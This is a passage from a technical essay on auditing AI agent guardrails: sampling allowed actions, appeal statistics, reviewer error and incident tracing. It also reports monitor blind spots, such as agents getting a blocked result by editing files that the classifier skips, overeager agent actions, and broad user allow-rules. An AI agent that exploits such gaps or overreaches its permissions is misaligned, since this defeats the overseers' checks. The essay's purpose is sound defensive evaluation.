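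But much of this is still a proposal. The existing software runs the full process for one sensor, using synthetic data, and it overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time. It also displays the near tie in the sensor example as 1.00 against 0.99, which a reviewer could easily mistake for high confidence in both. Nobody has measured whether the method improves decisions or how much work it creates for reviewers. A full review before every action would be far too slow for a coding agent, so the method suits disputed blocks better than routine verdicts.

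### What appeal figures can and can't show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The share of appealed decisions that are reversed can differ greatly from the overall error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal.

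Suppose a guardrail blocks 10,000 actions in a year, and 1,500 of the blocks are wrong. People appeal 10% of the wrong blocks and 1% of the correct ones. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong blocks that reach them and about 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 150 | 85 | 235 |
| Reversals | 120 | 4 | 124 |

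The guardrail was wrong in 15% of its blocks. Reviewers reversed 53% of the appealed blocks, which amounts to 1.2% of all blocks. Neither reversal figure is the error rate, but a critic could quote the 53% as proof that the guardrail is wrong more than half the time, and the company could reply with the 1.2%.

The reversal rate can also improve while the guardrail stays the same. Suppose the company stops clearly notifying users of blocks, and users appeal only 15 of the 1,500 wrong blocks. If everything else stays the same, the reviewers reverse 16 of 100 appeals, and the rate falls from 53% to 16%. Reviewers who defer to the guardrail would lower it further. A company that rewards its staff for a low reversal rate therefore gives them a reason to make appeals difficult.

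To estimate the share of blocks that are wrong, the company has to review a random sample of all blocks, including those nobody appealed. If 30 blocks in a sample of 200 turn out to be wrong, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. The reviewers need the same outside facts they would look for in an appeal.

Appeals still help find the causes of wrong blocks. Ten appeals involving accountants and suppliers who have changed address are enough to show that the contact list is out of date, whatever their share of all blocks.

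## How can wrong allows be found when nobody complains?

A random sample of blocked emails lets the company estimate how often its guardrail stops harmless emails, but gives no information about the harmful emails it allowed. When the guardrail blocks the payroll email, the employee finds out and has a reason to object. If the guardrail lets the payroll file go to a fraudster, the employee thinks the job is done, the fraudster keeps quiet, and the staff listed in the file don't know it was sent. The first complaint might come from a lender more than a year later, if one comes at all.

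Online platforms have a similar problem with user reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The estimate doesn't rely on reports, because people under-report many harms, some users want to see the content, and rare violations produce too few reports to measure. Across Pinterest's policies, this share correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

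### Why a log of blocks isn't enough

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that select documents for people to review, as in a lawsuit. It proves that reviewing only the selected documents can't put any useful limit on how many relevant ones the filter missed. The same argument applies to a guardrail. Two companies could have identical logs of blocks even if every allowed action was harmless at one and harmful at the other. Any calculation based only on the blocks would give the same answer for both, so a company has to review some of its allows.

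A log with no blocks is just as uninformative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automated gate meant to catch faulty conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate didn't use these notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed check. This gate checked quality rather than permissions, but a guardrail that similarly didn't use its model's warnings would also produce a log with no blocks.

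### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer examines $n$ randomly chosen allows and finds nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of all allows is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is about $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the concern behind it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding there is no risk.

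| Allows reviewed, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the wrong-allow rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 713 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 actions in its snapshot. If a random sample of that size from a much larger stream of approvals contained no wrong allows, the 95% upper confidence bound on the wrong-allow rate would be about 0.42%, or 4,200 per million approvals. One wrong allow in the sample would raise the bound to 0.66%.

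The wrong-allow rate is a share of all allows, while the false-negative rate is a share of all harmful actions. Suppose a guardrail allows 100,000 actions in a month and correctly blocks 100 harmful ones. If the wrong-allow rate is at most 0.1%, up to 100 of the allows were wrong, so the guardrail may have missed half of all harmful actions. To estimate the false-negative rate, the company needs to review samples of both allows and blocks.

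To rule out 100 or more wrong allows among those 100,000 with 95% confidence, a reviewer must find none in a random sample of 2,952. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound implies that any audit that gives the same guarantee and passes a perfect guardrail 95% of the time must inspect at least 900 allows on average. This holds even if the auditor reads every block and chooses each allow based on the earlier ones.

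Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. By Kaur's method, a guardrail with a wrong-allow rate of 0.1% would produce a sample of 713 with no wrong allows about 49% of the time, and a guardrail with a rate of 0.05% would do so about 70% of the time. A clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate. Reviewers would need about 4,600 clean reviews to cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value.

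The rarer wrong allows are, the more allows an audit has to sample. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar limit for calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Miscalibration becomes undetectable when the sample size times the error rate falls below about 1. The theorem doesn't directly cover wrong-allow rates, but the arithmetic is similar. If one allow in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one.

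For very rare harms, Kaur recommends tests that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply, rather than ever larger samples. A company could test its guardrail with harmful actions it designed itself. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Such tests measure how well a guardrail catches the actions its testers thought of, but not how many harmful actions it allows in real use.

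### Reviewing risky allows more often

A company can find more wrong allows per review if it has some idea which allows are likely to be wrong. Allows that scored just below the threshold are good candidates for review, since a slightly higher score would have blocked them. Allows that could do serious harm also deserve extra reviews, even if few of them are wrong. A customer who can't get scores from a hosted guardrail can still group actions by type, for example by separating emails that contain staff data from edits to a draft.

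Suppose the company puts 4,000 of its 100,000 monthly allows in a high-risk group and reviews a quarter of them, but only one in 48 of the rest:

| | High-risk allows | Routine allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed in the month | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Found to be wrong | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Weight of each reviewed allow | 4 | 48 | |
| Estimated wrong allows | 80 | 48 | 128 |

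The reviewers found 21 wrong allows in 3,000, or 0.7%, but that figure is far too high for the guardrail as a whole because the sample contains so many risky actions. Weighting corrects this. Each high-risk allow in the sample represents 4 allows and each routine one represents 48, so the estimate is 128 wrong allows, or 0.13%. With $N_h$ allows in group $h$, of which the company reviews $n_h$ and finds $k_h$ wrong, the overall rate is

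$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as the company picks at random within each group. A plain random sample of 3,000 would probably have found about four wrong allows instead of 21, giving the company far fewer examples to learn from. Precision improves less, with the standard error falling from about 64 wrong allows to about 50, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the routine group. Even if the reviewers had found nothing wrong in that group, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 144 wrong allows there.

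Pinterest's system extends the idea by giving each item its own chance of selection, based on its number of views and a risk score, and then weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. The score affects only which items the system selects, and never counts as evidence that an item breaks the rules. Every item has some chance of selection, including those without a score. A guardrail audit also needs to give every action some chance of selection, because the guardrail may give a harmful action a low score if it mistakes a vague request for consent, as auto mode's classifier sometimes did.

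The benefit of selecting by score depends on how well the score predicts errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined groups with score-based selection inside each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate with about a ninth of the mean squared error of a random sample. On breast cancer data, selecting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better. On another set of digits, selecting by score alone beat the combination.

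If the company changes its threshold or rules because of what the reviewers found, it needs a fresh sample to judge the new version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the company finalizes the system and the audit plan before anyone looks at the results.

Even when the overall rate is low, reviewers may also have missed some kinds of mistake. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing. Testers update an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, and stop once the bound falls below a limit they set beforehand. In its simplest form, the method assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it would be less reliable if the agent started doing different work.

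### When the reviewer is wrong

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. When wrong allows are rare, even a very good reviewer's mistakes can distort the estimate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reviewed allows are wrong, and the reviewer catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That adds about 10 false alarms, so the reviewer reports about 19 wrong allows, nearly twice the true number. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the total would be about 109.

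If the company knows how often its reviewer errs, it can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Here $q$ is the share of allows that the reviewer calls wrong, $r$ is the share of truly wrong allows that the reviewer catches, and $f$ is the false alarm rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

For the reviewer with a 1% false alarm rate, this gives $(0.0109 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01)$, or about 0.1%, which is correct. But if the company had estimated the false alarm rate at 0.9%, it would have got about 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would have got a negative number. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 actions known to be harmless.

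*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with error rates estimated from examples that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) is more cautious, citing earlier work in epidemiology that shows the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw one. The correction also fails when the reviewer flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out, in discussing their ordering agent, that no correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that reports no defects.

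Checking the reviewer's findings is usually better. A second person can examine 19 suspected wrong allows in a day or two, phone the recipients where necessary and remove most of the false alarms. Pinterest does something similar when its figures jump, by sending experts the items that most influence the estimate.

Rechecking the reviewer's findings doesn't recover the wrong allows that the reviewer missed. The company can estimate the share the reviewer misses by adding known wrong allows to the queue. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, the upper bound on the rate of wrong allows, from a sample of 713 in which the reviewer found none, rises from 0.42% to about 0.52%.

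A language model can review far more allows than people can, but even the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's tests had a flip rate of 0.13%, which is higher than a wrong-allow rate of 0.1%. A model can still review the allows first if people check its findings and a random sample of the actions it passed.

Reviewers also need to know what an action did. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding software. A file in the workspace defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only temporary files in one workspace but deletes the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who has only the command can't tell these cases apart.

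The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the guardrail a short report of the effects before deciding whether to keep them. In a test where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The reports are also small enough to store with every allow. One took up 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 for the full trace.

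Finally, people may disagree about which allows were wrong. OpenAI's figure of 99.3% for prompt injection covers three kinds of attack, and falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions. A company should therefore write down what counts as a wrong allow before it draws a sample.

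### From an incident back to the verdict

Sampling will probably miss a wrong allow that happens once in 100,000 actions, but the harm may eventually reveal it. Suppose the company had set its threshold at 0.70, so the guardrail allowed the payroll email with its score of 0.62, and the new address belonged to a fraudster. Fourteen months later, a lender reports fraudulent loans in the names of three employees. Investigators could work backwards:

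1. The loan applications quote salary details that match the March payroll file.
2. The tool and mail logs show who opened or sent that file. One copy went to an outside address on 30 March.
3. The email's identifier leads to the guardrail's decision, an allow with a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.70.
4. The stored input shows that the address wasn't on the contact list, and the policy version shows whether that should have been enough to block the email.
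5. A search of the other records finds allows with the same cause.

The last step can prevent further harm. The investigators would start with other emails to the same address, then look for staff data sent to any unlisted address, and then examine sensitive emails that scored between 0.50 and 0.70. If they found leaks, they could warn the people affected before anyone used their data. But they shouldn't estimate the overall wrong-allow rate from the number of cases they find, because they searched where they expected to find mistakes.

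*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. It notes that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which omits sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. In the payroll case, public data might reveal the fraud but not the email that made it possible.

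Incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice them. Anthropic took its 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set contains no actions that everyone overlooked, and those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. The miss rate for overeager actions in general could therefore be higher than 17%.

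### Actions that no guardrail model examined

An investigation may also lead to an action that has no verdict because a fixed rule allowed it before it reached the model. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without using its classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

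Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and its classifier missed 70% of those it examined. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the classifier has since changed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use today. But an auditor who sampled only the classifier's allows would have left out more than a third of the actions that changed something.

Users can widen this gap by adding their own rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code without review. They also warn that a model could do harm without leaving the sandbox.

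The company should therefore log these actions too, with the tool call, the rule that allowed it and that rule's version. For file edits, it should also keep hashes of the file before and after. Anthropic skips the classifier for project edits because people can review them through version control, but a repository normally keeps only committed changes and doesn't record which rule allowed them.

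Actions allowed by fixed rules can then form a third group in the sample. Even if all 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot had been checked and found correct, that would not show whether the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox were rightly allowed. If a random sample of 300 of those actions contained no wrong allows, the estimated upper bound for all 9,280 would be about 90.
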